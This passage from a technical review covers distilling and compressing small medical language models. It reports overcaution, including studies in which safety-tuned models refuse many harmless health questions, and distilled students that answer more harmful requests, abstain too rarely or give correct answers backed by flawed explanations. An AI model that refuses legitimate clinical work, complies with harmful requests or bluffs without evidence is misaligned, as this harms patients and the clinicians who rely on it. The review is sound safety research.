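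The damage was smaller in the two larger students, but it didn't disappear. Mistral-7B, the weakest model, improved in both its answers and its explanations. The improvement in its explanations is less certain, because Kimi labeled 14.9% of its steps uncertain after distillation and almost none before. If all of those steps were wrong, its error rate would be unchanged.

The three smallest students started far apart and finished between 45% and 50%. Perhaps a model of that size makes about this many mistakes when it imitates a much stronger medical writer. If so, a model whose explanations were already better than that would get worse, and one whose explanations were worse would improve.

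The pattern held on other medical questions. On MedMCQA, the Indian entrance-exam questions, the MedQA-trained student was no more accurate than before, but its error rate rose from 32.2% to 49.5%.

Outside medicine, the results were mixed. On school science questions, a separately distilled student's accuracy improved from 92.6% to 94.6%, and its step errors changed little, from 9.2% to 8.6%. Jiang and colleagues argue that the danger is greatest when a short answer tests only a small part of a long explanation. The science result fits this argument because those explanations were brief and closely tied to the answer. The mathematics result fits less well, since each step of a calculation usually affects the answer, yet step errors on school mathematics problems rose from 6.7% to 11.3% while accuracy hardly changed. The researchers treat mathematics as a separate case because the teacher's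 steps were already worse than the untrained student's.

Right answers with bad explanations can also arise without distillation. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model diagnosed 95% of cases correctly, but about 68% of its explanations contained a clinical error. On the Spanish exam, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues compared models' reasons for rejecting wrong options with physicians' explanations. Qwen3-8B rejected at least one option for an unsound reason in 38% of its correct answers, compared with 13% to 19% for three larger models. The models were just as confident in those answers as in the soundly reasoned ones. Here too, a language model judged the reasons, and it sometimes marked a correct reason wrong when the question contained a double negative.

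### Why extraction may be safer to distill

A student that extracts facts can give the exact line it used. If it reports a creatinine of 1.8, software can search the record for that line, and a nurse can read it in a few seconds. Explanations are harder to check because they often depend on facts that aren't in the record. In the Spanish study, MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer as the cause of a patient's clubbed fingertips, but it rejected pulmonary fibrosis because it claimed the disease doesn't usually cause clubbing. Pulmonary fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing, but nothing in that patient's record would have shown this.

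The same difference affects training. A developer can discard any extraction example whose quotation doesn't appear in the record, but needs a medical expert to check an explanation. The quotation check is only a partial safeguard, since a matching quotation may be about a relative or an old test result. There is no direct comparison between the two kinds of task. Woo and colleagues scored their students' answers but did not audit the explanations.

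Some explanations can have a checkable basis too. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned clinical guidelines into small computer programs. For metformin, a program would compare the patient's eGFR with the FDA's thresholds. Running the program on an invented patient gives the right answer, and a language model then describes the branches the program followed. A second set of examples covers how the advice should change when one fact about the patient changes.

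Training on these examples raised Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy on four medical tests from 53.3% to 58.8%. Training on the plain text of the guidelines lowered it to 48.5%. In 30 cases that both the new model and OpenAI's GPT-5.0 had diagnosed correctly, physicians usually preferred the new model's reasoning.

That comparison doesn't show whether training improved the student's explanations, because the physicians didn't see any from the untrained Qwen model. Finding out would require auditing the same model's explanations step by step before and after training, and again after any quantization, which can also change them.

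## Refusals and abstentions after distillation

A model should refuse a request for help with poisoning someone, and it should abstain when it lacks evidence, for example when a doctor asks about starting metformin and the record contains no kidney test. Developers train refusals into a model before they release it, but later training can weaken them, even when the new examples are harmless. Two experiments from 2026 measured this effect in distillation. Student models in the first were trained to copy answers to ordinary questions, and those in the second were trained to copy a safer model's refusals. In both experiments, most students answered more harmful requests than before. There is less evidence about abstention, and little of it concerns distilled medical models.

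### Distilling on harmless instructions

In the first experiment, from September, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues distilled three small open models, each from a larger model in the same family (*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, 2026). Llama 3.2 3B had a teacher with 8 billion parameters, Gemma 2 2B had one with 9 billion, and Qwen2.5 3B had one with 7 billion. All three students had already been through safety training.

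The researchers used LoRA to train the students on about 11,400 everyday instructions with written answers from Dolly, a public dataset. One example is a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn. Half of the loss was cross-entropy on the written answers, and the other half was the forward KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities.

They then tested each student on four sets of harmful requests. AdvBench has 520 requests and JailbreakBench has 200, most of them direct instructions. SORRY-Bench has 440 across 44 categories, and HarmBench supplied 1,600, five for each of 320 harmful behaviors. The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Plain" and "chat" are two formats for the training examples.

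| Student | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B before | 3.0 | 7.3 | 26.7 | 12.2 |
| Distilled, plain | 3.1 | 6.0 | 27.4 | 29.8 |
| Distilled, chat | 5.0 | 8.8 | 30.9 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2B before | 0.0 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 11.6 |
| Distilled, plain | 0.0 | 1.5 | 19.2 | 14.3 |
| Distilled, chat | 4.0 | 6.5 | 51.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 3B before | 0.0 | 2.8 | 36.3 | 17.7 |
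| Distilled, plain | 1.1 | 3.3 | 34.9 | 17.8 |
| Distilled, chat | 5.9 | 11.0 | 41.0 | 30.8 |

Distillation in the chat format raised all twelve rates. The damage was greatest on HarmBench for Llama and on SORRY-Bench for Gemma, so a developer who ran only one of these tests could easily have missed the worst of it. The students did get better at following instructions, and their average word overlap with reference answers rose from 20–22 points out of 100 to 29–30.

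Ordinary training on harmless answers seems to be enough to weaken refusals, at least on SORRY-Bench, so the teacher may contribute little to the damage. Budathoki and colleagues also trained the students on the written answers alone, in the chat format. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma reached 53.2% without a teacher and 51.4% with one, Qwen 41.7% and 41.0%, and Llama 28.7% and 30.9%. Some of the paper's other figures for this training contradict each other, but the SORRY-Bench results agree across its tables.

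### What the chat template does

A chat template wraps each message in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In the plain format, the same text follows the words "Instruction" and "Response". Budathoki and colleagues suspect that a model's refusals become tied to the chat markers, and that harmless answers placed after those markers overwrite this link. They tested every student with the chat template because people normally use these models that way.

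Plain training left eleven of the twelve rates within about 3 points of where they started. The exception was Llama on HarmBench, which rose from 12.2% to 29.8%. Changing the loss to reverse KL, or to forward and reverse KL combined, removed that rise and left the rate at about 12.5%. Chat training remained harmful with reverse KL, with rates of 26.6% for Llama on HarmBench and 41.3% for Gemma on SORRY-Bench.

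Plain training also taught the students less. Their word overlap reached only 24 or 25 points, so they may have refused more because they had changed less. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because the plain-distilled Llama followed instructions less well than a Llama trained in the chat format without a teacher, yet answered more harmful requests on HarmBench (29.8% against 22.5%). But their argument depends on the 29.8% figure, which is an exception. Under the other losses, the plain-distilled Llama answered only 12.5%, which supports the explanation they reject.

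Plain training also seems to shift some of the damage to prompts sent without the chat template. On SORRY-Bench without the template, the plain-trained students answered a share of harmful requests 13 to 21 percentage points higher than the original models did. The plain-trained Qwen answered 57.7%, slightly more than the chat-trained one. A hospital that always applies the template might never see this problem, but anyone who can send the model unformatted text could encounter it.

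Mixing the two formats gives a compromise. With half the examples in each format, Gemma's word overlap was 29.6, close to the 30.2 from pure chat training, and its SORRY-Bench rate was 38.9% instead of 51.4%. Llama's HarmBench rate was 23.1% instead of 39.8%.

During distillation, the student and the teacher can each receive the question in one of two templates. Budathoki and colleagues tried all four combinations on two of the families and concluded that the student's template is the main cause of the damage. The table shows the change in attack success rate, in percentage points.

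| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | +0.6 | +17.6 | +3.1 | +2.7 |
| Plain | Chat | −0.4 | −0.7 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Chat | Plain | +1.6 | +1.3 | +2.3 | +1.2 |
| Chat | Chat | +4.1 | +27.6 | +35.3 | +8.0 |

These results don't support the paper's conclusion very well. Losses were slightly larger when only the student used the chat template than when only the teacher did, but the difference was at most 2 points. The largest losses came when both used it. In three of the four columns, losses were larger when both used the plain format than when only the student used the chat template. If the student's template were the main cause, the third row would look much more like the fourth.

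Mismatched formats may also interfere with learning in general. When Gemma trained on chat-formatted answers without a teacher, its SORRY-Bench rate rose by 37 points, but it rose by only 2 when the researchers added a plain-format teacher to the same kind of training. That teacher may have kept the student close to its original behavior, preventing useful changes too. The paper gives no word-overlap scores for the mismatched students, so a developer can't tell whether mismatching formats is an easy safeguard or just makes distillation fail.

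### A shift in the refusal direction

The researchers also looked for the change inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Averaging the activations over many harmful prompts, averaging them over many harmless ones and subtracting gives a "refusal direction":

r = (mean for harmful prompts − mean for harmless prompts) / length of that difference

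They compared each student's direction with its original direction by cosine similarity, where 1 means no change. They also measured the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction. A smaller gap means the model separates the two kinds of prompt less clearly.

| Student | Similarity, plain | Similarity, chat | Gap before | Gap, plain | Gap, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.99 | 0.53 | 368.8 | 355.8 | 175.6 |
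| Llama 3B | 0.97 | 0.75 | 20.4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.99 | 0.54 | 118.5 | 110.7 | 83.2 |

Chat training therefore changed much more than the wording of the answers. But the size of the shift poorly predicts the damage, since Llama's direction moved least under chat training and Llama had the largest increase on HarmBench. The harmless prompts also came from Dolly, the collection the students trained on, so training could have changed how a student represents those prompts. That would rotate the direction even if the student handled harmful prompts the same way as before.

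A small experiment gives some evidence that the refusal direction affects behavior. The researchers added the original model's direction to the activations of the plain-trained students and gave them 40 harmful prompts. The number of prompts answered fell from six to two for Llama, from three to zero for Gemma and from five to zero for Qwen. They don't report trying this on the chat-trained students, where it was needed more, or checking whether the altered models also refused harmless questions.

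### Copying a safer teacher's refusals

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) tried distilling the refusals themselves, which a developer might expect to prevent these losses. The researchers sent 28,190 prompts in ten languages, drawn from a collection of safety tests, to o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, and trained three open student models on its replies. They then tested the models on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher, o1-mini, answered 3.1% of these prompts.

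| Attack success rate | Before | After, main run | Range of repeated runs | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 11.7–13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 18.8–21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.2–8.9% | 4.0% |

Gemma and Qwen became less safe in every run. Llama's attack success rate did not change significantly, but in three of its four runs the share of safe responses fell from 77% to between 71% and 72%, because more responses made no sense or missed the question. These responses count as failed attacks, so a confused model can look safe. Before distillation, 87% of Qwen's responses in Swahili made no sense or missed the question. Training made Qwen more fluent in Swahili, even though the training data contained no Swahili, and it gave harmful answers more often.

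Larger students had the same problem to different degrees. The rate rose from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma 3 12B, from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama 2 13B, and from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3 14B. LoRA wasn't the cause either, since training all of Gemma 2's weights still produced a rate of 19.8%.

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may reinforce each other. One is the large number of borderline examples, in which the teacher gave a safe answer but discussed the dangerous subject in detail. A language model classified 33.1% of the teacher's replies as borderline, 57.2% as simple refusals and 9.7% as neither. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, the teacher, o1-mini, discussed the argument and rejected it, while the Gemma student listed several of his ideas and explained their appeal.

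Another possible explanation is that the student magnifies the teacher's own weaknesses. The teacher sometimes complied with harmful requests, and those replies stayed in the training data. The last is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases older abilities. The researchers see a sign of this in the students' accuracy on school mathematics, which fell by 5 to 8 points.

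They tested the first explanation by training new students only on the simple refusals. Llama and Qwen became safer than before any distillation. Gemma became safer than after the first distillation but was still more than twice as likely as the original model to answer a harmful request. Mathematics scores, however, did not recover. Llama scored 70.4% originally, 62.6% after the full training and 61.5% after training on simple refusals. General forgetting therefore can't explain most of the safety loss in Llama or Qwen.

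This repair doesn't prove that the borderline examples caused the problem. The new training set also left out the 9.7% of replies that were neither simple nor borderline, including the teacher's harmful answers. That set was 43% smaller too, and the researchers report no comparison with a random sample of the same size. A developer can use the filter without knowing which change helped, but would need to know before deciding how much borderline material is safe to keep.

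That decision matters in medicine because many good clinical answers are borderline by this definition. A nurse may need to know what dose of a drug is toxic or how an overdose progresses. A student trained only on short refusals could start refusing such questions, and the study doesn't report testing how often its students refused legitimate ones. Some of the fall in Llama's attack success rate, from 12.5% to 5.9%, could be due to this overcaution.

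There is less evidence from medical models. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained a student only on a medical model's harmless answers. The student responded unsafely to 86% of harmful test requests, compared with 66% for the medical model, which was weakly aligned.

### Answering without enough evidence

Abstaining differs from refusing because the question is usually legitimate, but the model has to detect that it lacks the knowledge to answer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) compared ordinary chat models with models trained to reason step by step. The study included four DeepSeek students with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, distilled from a much larger reasoning model.

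One test used questions about news from August to December 2025, so the answers weren't in any model's training data. The distilled models declined to answer 8.15% of these questions, while the chat models declined 24.52%. On harmless moral questions, which the models could have answered with "wrong" or "not wrong", the distilled models declined 32.0% and the chat models 0.5%.

Declining often isn't necessarily good. Another group of models, trained on written examples of reasoning, declined 77% of the 2025 questions but also 74% of questions about 2023, which their training data covered. Some apparent refusals may be formatting failures. The smallest model in that group declined every moral question when given no examples, but none when given five examples first.

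The comparison also can't show what distillation removes from a chat model, because DeepSeek built its students from base models, which had not been through the training that gave the chat models their refusals. In addition, the average for the chat models includes Qwen3-4B, which has no distilled counterpart in the study. This made distillation look worse on the moral questions, where Kini and colleagues report a fall in accuracy from 59.1% to 52.5%. Without Qwen3-4B, the chat models average 53.4%, which reduces the fall to 0.9 percentage points. Excluding it could also change the gap on recent news.

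The distilled models had a safety score of 20% on a set of harmful requests, compared with 80% for the chat models. But when the prompt included examples of declining to share private details, the distilled models revealed such details in only 5.1% of cases, compared with 22.4% for the chat models.

### Overconfidence from the teacher

A student may answer too readily because its teacher did. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Distillation Traps and Guards* that reinforcement learning encourages guessing, because it often rewards correct answers and gives nothing for admitting ignorance, and that distillation then passes the habit on. They base this on students that gave fluent but false answers to factual questions. The researchers had deliberately altered those students' teachers so that copying them would fail, so the idea is still a hypothesis about ordinary distillation.

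In the April 2026 study, researchers also tested ordinary teachers. They had students answer the same question several times, then compared the on-policy distillation loss for right and wrong answers. On SuperGPQA, a hard test of general knowledge, the loss favored a wrong answer over a right one for 60% to 66% of questions with Qwen3 teachers and about 38% with Gemma 3 teachers. The largest Qwen teacher, with 32 billion parameters, had the highest rate. This feedback could make students more confident in their wrong answers, although the researchers did not measure confidence directly.

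Stated confidence is also a poor basis for abstaining when the student is overconfident. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, the on-policy student's stated confidence averaged 97%, so a system that abstained below 80% would probably still have returned most of the student's wrong answers.

Medical models often fail to abstain when they should, even without distillation. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed important details from medical exam questions and added an option to abstain. Human reviewers judged that abstaining was right for 77.6% of the altered questions they checked, but the model abstained on only 13.2% of those. When it did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71.4% of the time.

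These percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention. The model abstained on seven questions and was right on five (71%). Abstaining at random would have been right about 78% of the time, so the sample gives no sign that the model could tell which questions called for abstention. The January 2026 paper nevertheless concludes that the model rarely abstains without need.

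### Tested and untested safeguards

Filtering the teacher's replies is the best-supported method for refusals so far, and it improved them in all three student models. A developer who adopts it should measure how many legitimate clinical questions the student model refuses. Mixing plain and chat formats reduced the damage to refusals in two model families, with little loss of usefulness. Neither method has been tested on a medical student model.

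The simplest way to encourage abstention that has evidence behind it is to give the model an explicit option to abstain. In Machcha and colleagues' tests, adding this option increased models' uncertainty more than removing important details from the question did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Including unanswerable questions in the training data can also help, as it did for Woo and colleagues' student model for extraction.

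A hospital that runs its own model can also use the model's probabilities. Machcha and colleagues used conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from questions with known answers. Suppose the model gives the correct option a probability of at least 0.15 on 90% of those questions. On a new question, the software keeps every option that reaches 0.15. If a student model gives the three metformin options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, two remain, so the system can pass the question to a doctor.

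The options kept will then include the correct one about 90% of the time, if new questions resemble the earlier ones. This is an average, so the rate could be much lower for patients with rare diseases. Machcha and colleagues found that most models were less accurate when more options remained, but they used the method to measure uncertainty and didn't test a rule for handing questions to a doctor.

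Kini and colleagues suggest adding terms to the training loss that preserve refusals and abstentions, but did not test any. They also recommend reporting how far a model's output probabilities diverge from those of a comparable chat model. That measure could miss a loss of abstention. On the recent-news questions, the smallest distilled model had a divergence of 12.3, slightly less than the 13.4 after ordinary instruction training. Zhan and colleagues retrained teachers to stay closer to their students, which made the students more accurate, but did not check whether the students abstained more appropriately.

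A separate guard model can catch some harmful answers that a student no longer refuses to give. Quantization can again change which requests the student refuses, so the final tests should use the compressed model that the hospital will run.

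## LingSante MedGuard: distilling medical safety checks

The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical guard model from November 2026 that doesn't depend on the generator's refusals. Its developers trained it using seven teacher models, one for overall verdicts and six for particular skills. It comes in versions with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, built on the open Qwen3.5 models. On the developers' benchmark, the smallest version scored within about 5 points of the largest, but all three did only slightly better than guessing on drug interactions.

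### What the guard decides

The guard receives a response, its context (such as the patient's question, record or scan) and the kind of risk to check for. It labels the response Safe or Unsafe and gives a reason. Medical safety covers advice that could injure a patient or delay care, compliance covers laws and professional rules, and ethics covers matters such as consent and discrimination.

In one case, a response recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL. It cites US Preventive Services Task Force guidance that excludes patients with LDL above 190. The correct verdict is Unsafe because the cited guidance doesn't apply to this patient. The statin may still be the right treatment, so a doctor who sees the verdict has to read the reason for it before changing the treatment.

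A response also counts as Unsafe when missing or conflicting information leaves a serious concern unresolved, so an Unsafe label doesn't always mean the answer is wrong.

### Seven teachers

The developers trained the main teacher, T0, on verdicts and reasons from all three areas. Many of its examples come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as two candidate drugs for the same patient, only one of which interacts with a drug the patient already takes. The six specialists have narrower jobs:

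- Rules: deciding which requirement applies to a case and whether the response meets it
- Calculations: checking formulas, units and patient values, and whether the record contains enough information to calculate at all
- Unsupported claims: comparing a response with the patient's record or scan
- Evidence: searching medical literature and judging whether it supports a claim
- Location: finding the sentence with the error, or the place where a warning is missing
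- Report reading: extracting test names, values and units from images of medical reports

The statin case needs the first and fourth of these skills, because the limit of 190 is in the guideline, not the patient's record. Once trained, the student does all of this work itself. At 16 bits, six specialists with 27 billion parameters each would take 324 GB of memory, while the smallest student takes 8 GB.

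### Demonstrations, then feedback

In the first stage, the assigned teacher writes a demonstration for each training input, and the student trains on it with the text loss, averaged over the demonstration's T tokens. The loss excludes search results, so the student learns to write searches but not to make up their results.

The second stage is on-policy distillation, with the assigned teacher scoring the student's response. With p and q again standing for the teacher's and student's probabilities, each token gets an advantage:

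Aₜ = log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

loss = −(1/T) Σₜ Aₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The software treats Aₜ as a constant during the update. The update raises the student's probability for tokens whose probability is higher under the teacher than under the student, and lowers it for the rest.

The statin case requires a verdict, so its teacher is T0. As an invented example, suppose T0 gives "Unsafe" a probability of 0.90 and "Safe" 0.10, while the student gives them 0.60 and 0.40. If the student writes "Safe", the advantage is ln(0.10/0.40) = −1.39. If it writes "Unsafe", the advantage is ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.41. The average advantage, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.31, which is the negative of the reverse KL divergence.

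The teacher also scores the reason that follows the verdict, but after a mistaken "Safe" it may simply favor words that defend the mistake.

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed this second stage in *MOPD* for a general-purpose model with 30 billion parameters. The model learned from teachers that specialized in mathematics, following instructions and software engineering, and it closed 91% to 95% of the gap to each teacher. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), developers of large models including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 have since used the method.

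The teachers in that experiment had all started as copies of the student. The student scored 54.5% on a 2026 mathematics competition before distillation and 65.3% after distillation with the original mathematics teacher. When Ma and colleagues replaced that teacher with a stronger model of different origin, the student scored 51.6%. For teachers of different origin, Song and Zheng describe a variant that copies only how each teacher's scores changed during its own training.

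MedGuard's developers tried to reduce this mismatch in the first stage. Their earlier training examples came from several model families, so they used the 27-billion-parameter specialists to generate new ones. This brought the 4-billion-parameter student's verdict probabilities about 10% closer to the teacher's.

Skills can transfer unevenly even when every question goes to the right teacher. *Open-MOPD* (2026) traces this partly to tasks with long answers, which supply more of the training tokens. MedGuard's formula divides by the length of each response, which should limit the problem but also gives a one-word verdict little weight in a long response.

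### Scores on the 11 parts

The benchmark contains 7,294 pairs of responses, each with one safe and one unsafe response, adapted from five public datasets. Physicians checked 500 responses in each of the three areas and agreed with 96.0% to 99.2% of the labels. The table gives F1 in percent. Because the classes are balanced, random guessing scores about 50%.

| Part | Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | MedGuard 4B | MedGuard 9B | MedGuard 27B |
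|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, HealthBench | 74.2 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| Safety, MedSafetyBench | 77.7 | 89.4 | 87.2 | 97.9 |
| Safety, claims about scans | 83.3 | 88.3 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Safety, medical reports | 64.1 | 77.0 | 72.9 | 77.0 |
| Safety, drug interactions | 49.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 59.1 |
| Safety, contraindications | 53.9 | 59.0 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Compliance, HealthBench | 84.5 | 88.1 | 87.3 | 92.6 |
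| Compliance, MedSafetyBench | 89.1 | 90.4 | 90.8 | 97.4 |
| Compliance, claims about scans | 95.5 | 96.4 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Ethics, HealthBench | 81.2 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 91.6 |
| Ethics, MedSafetyBench | 85.8 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 97.6 |
| Mean | 76.3 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 87.4 |

The smallest guard scores an average of 5.1 points lower than the largest. The gaps are widest on ethics (9.6 and 7.6 points) and on the MedSafetyBench safety cases (8.5 points), but the two guards match on medical reports. The 9-billion-parameter version is hardly better than the smallest, so a hospital choosing between those two could save memory by using the smallest.

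The prescription results are a serious weakness in a medical guard. Model size makes little difference to them, and even Claude Fable 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, scored only 57.2% on interactions and 66.7% on contraindications. Interactions and contraindications make up a third of the pairs but only two of the 11 scores in the mean, which makes the overall result look better. A conventional drug-interaction database may be safer for checking prescriptions.

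Claude Fable 5 averaged 84.8% over all 11 parts, which falls between the scores of the smallest and largest guards. The comparison favors MedGuard because its developers built both the benchmark and the training data, often using the same technique of changing one detail between paired examples. They also had no complete check for overlap between the benchmark and every model's training data. On one compliance part, the trained guards and the older comparison models answered different sets of questions.

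Another test used medical reasoning with inserted errors. The smallest guard scored 82.0%, compared with 67.6% for the untrained model. When the inserted error left the final answer unchanged, the guard scored 90.3%. A guard might therefore catch some of the bad explanations that Jiang and colleagues found behind distilled students' correct answers. However, inserted errors may be easier to spot than a student's own, and the developers adapted this test, too, from an existing benchmark.

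### What each stage and specialist adds

| Mean F1 | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.3 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| Trained on examples from mixed sources | 79.8 | 80.7 | 82.3 |
| First stage without the specialists' data | 79.9 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| First stage | 81.7 | 81.8 | 84.7 |
| Both stages | 82.3 | 82.4 | 87.4 |

For the two smaller guards, the first stage produced at least 90% of the improvement and the second added only 0.6 points. At 4 billion parameters, the second stage lowered scores by 3.4 points on safety claims about scans and by 2.5 points on medical reports. It added 2.7 points for the largest guard, perhaps because that guard is the same size as its specialist teachers and so starts out more like them.

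Two alternatives to the second stage did much worse. Averaging the weights of seven expert models gave 73.5% at 4 billion parameters, below the untrained model. Khattab and colleagues merged retrievers more successfully, but they tuned how much each expert contributed. Reinforcement learning after the first stage lowered the mean to 68.8%, as the guard learned to favor the label "Safe".

To measure each specialist's contribution, the developers repeated the first stage at 4 billion parameters, leaving out one specialist's data each time. The score fell by 1.7 points without the data on unsupported claims, 1.2 without the data on rules, 0.8 without the data on report reading, and 0.5 for each of the other three. These losses add up to 5.2 points, but leaving out all six specialists lowered the score by only 1.8, so the effects are not independent. Some of the smaller ones may also be chance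 variation between training runs.

The next table uses the specialists' own results to compare teacher and student directly on five skills. Each skill has a different measure, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Skill | Untrained 4B | MedGuard 4B | MedGuard 27B | 27B specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 56.6 | 83.0 | 77.3 | 81.8 |
| Unsupported claims | 65.9 | 86.9 | 94.2 | 94.1 |
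| Evidence | 60.3 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| Location | 43.7 | 69.4 | 74.0 | 77.4 |
| Report reading | 63.8 | 68.9 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Rules | 78.9 | 79.3 | 91.5 | not reported |

The smallest guard comes close to its teacher on evidence and outperforms it on calculations, although the calculation test measures only whether a calculation is possible. It remains well behind its teacher on locating errors and shows barely any improvement on rules.

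The rule specialist also has a 4-billion-parameter version, which averaged 92.1% on eight of the benchmark's 11 parts, compared with 88.8% for the guard of the same size. Fitting all seven teachers into one small model may therefore have reduced accuracy. However, the specialist may have had the relevant rules in its prompt, since its ethics average matches the result it got that way.

The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* gives no score for T0, the teacher that supplies the verdicts, so outside readers cannot tell how much of T0's accuracy the students kept.

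### False alarms when unsafe answers are rare

Half the responses in the benchmark are unsafe, but the share should be far lower in a working hospital system. If 2% of 10,000 answers were unsafe, for example, there would be 200 unsafe answers and 9,800 safe ones.

The report doesn't give the guard's false-alarm rate. If the guard is equally accurate on safe and unsafe answers, its F1 on a balanced benchmark equals its accuracy. The smallest guard would then catch 82.3% of the 200 unsafe answers, or 165, and wrongly flag 17.7% of the 9,800 safe ones, or 1,735. Of its 1,900 alarms, 91% would be false, compared with 18% on the balanced benchmark.

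The table adds the largest guard, under the same assumption, and two specialists whose error rates can be worked out from their published scores.

| Checker | Unsafe answers caught | Missed | False alarms | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGuard 4B | 165 | 35 | 1,735 | 91% |
| MedGuard 27B | 175 | 25 | 1,235 | 88% |
| Calculation specialist, 27B | 188 | 12 | 2,989 | 94% |
| Evidence specialist, 27B | 106 | 94 | about 200 | 65% |

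The evidence specialist raises far fewer false alarms but misses almost half of the unsafe answers. The largest guard would have to flag fewer than 2% of safe answers for half of its alarms to be correct. False-alarm rates could be lower in real use than on the benchmark, because the benchmark's safe responses are close copies of unsafe ones and ordinary answers should be easier to clear.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged answer. Sending it back to the generator for revision takes only computing time, but the revision could spoil a correct answer. If a doctor reviews it instead, that takes staff time, and doctors who see nine false alarms for every real one may stop reading them. Generators can also be too cautious even without a separate safety check. *Health-ORSC-Bench*, a test of needless refusals, reports that safety-tuned models frequently refuse up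 to 80% of difficult but harmless health questions.

Counting uncertainty as Unsafe can cause more alarms, and searching for evidence can remove some of them. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model searched for evidence on only 39 of 706 medical claims. It rejected one correct claim about nerve cells for lack of supporting evidence without having searched for any. The trained evidence specialist of the same size found the original study and accepted the claim.

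The trained specialists ran at least one search on every question and could run up to four. The developers don't report the delay or the price. Each search adds text for the guard to process, and a 27-billion-parameter guard needs over three times as much arithmetic per token as an 8-billion-parameter generator. The most accurate guard could therefore cost more to run than the model it checks.

### Putting a system prompt into the weights

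A cheaper approach is to train the generator to behave as if it had been given a set of instructions. Ye and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with system prompts, the standing instructions an operator places before every question. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student and is given the system prompt. The student answers without it and is trained with the reverse KL loss.

The medical prompt is for giving accurate, well-explained answers to exam questions. The "safety" prompt is for judging whether posts are offensive or hateful, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The table shows percent accuracy on 500 questions per task. In ordinary distillation, the student trained on text the teacher generated.

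| Model and task | No prompt | With prompt | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, offensive posts | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, offensive posts | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
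| Qwen2.5 7B, offensive posts | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

The students beat the same models given the prompt, probably because they had also been trained on similar questions. The scores are somewhat inflated, since each is the average of a training run's three best versions, chosen by their scores on the test itself. With 500 questions, the gaps of one or two points between the two kinds of distillation could be chance. Llama 3.2 3B started at 30.7% on yes/no questions, well below guessing, so much of its improvement probably came from learning to answer in the required format.

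On-policy training also damaged other skills less. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the offensive-posts prompt from a larger teacher, it kept its accuracy on medical questions and scored about 4 points higher than the ordinarily distilled version.

The medical prompt is about 80 words long, so removing it saves little computing per question. The saving would matter more for instructions several pages long. But a hospital can edit a prompt as soon as a guideline changes, whereas it would have to retrain a model with the old instructions in its weights. MedGuard's rule specialists scored 1.2 to 3.6 points higher with the applicable rules in the prompt, so a guard can keep at least some of its rules in the prompt, where staff can update them.

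## Clinical models after quantization and pruning

Developers often quantize a model after distilling it, so a hospital may install a version that no one has tested. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, September 2026) compared quantized versions of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to their 16-bit originals. The 8-bit versions did about as well as the originals on medical exams. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 7B also kept its exam scores but refused fewer harmful requests. Several of the study's other findings rest on scores no better than guessing.

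### How GPTQ rounds the weights

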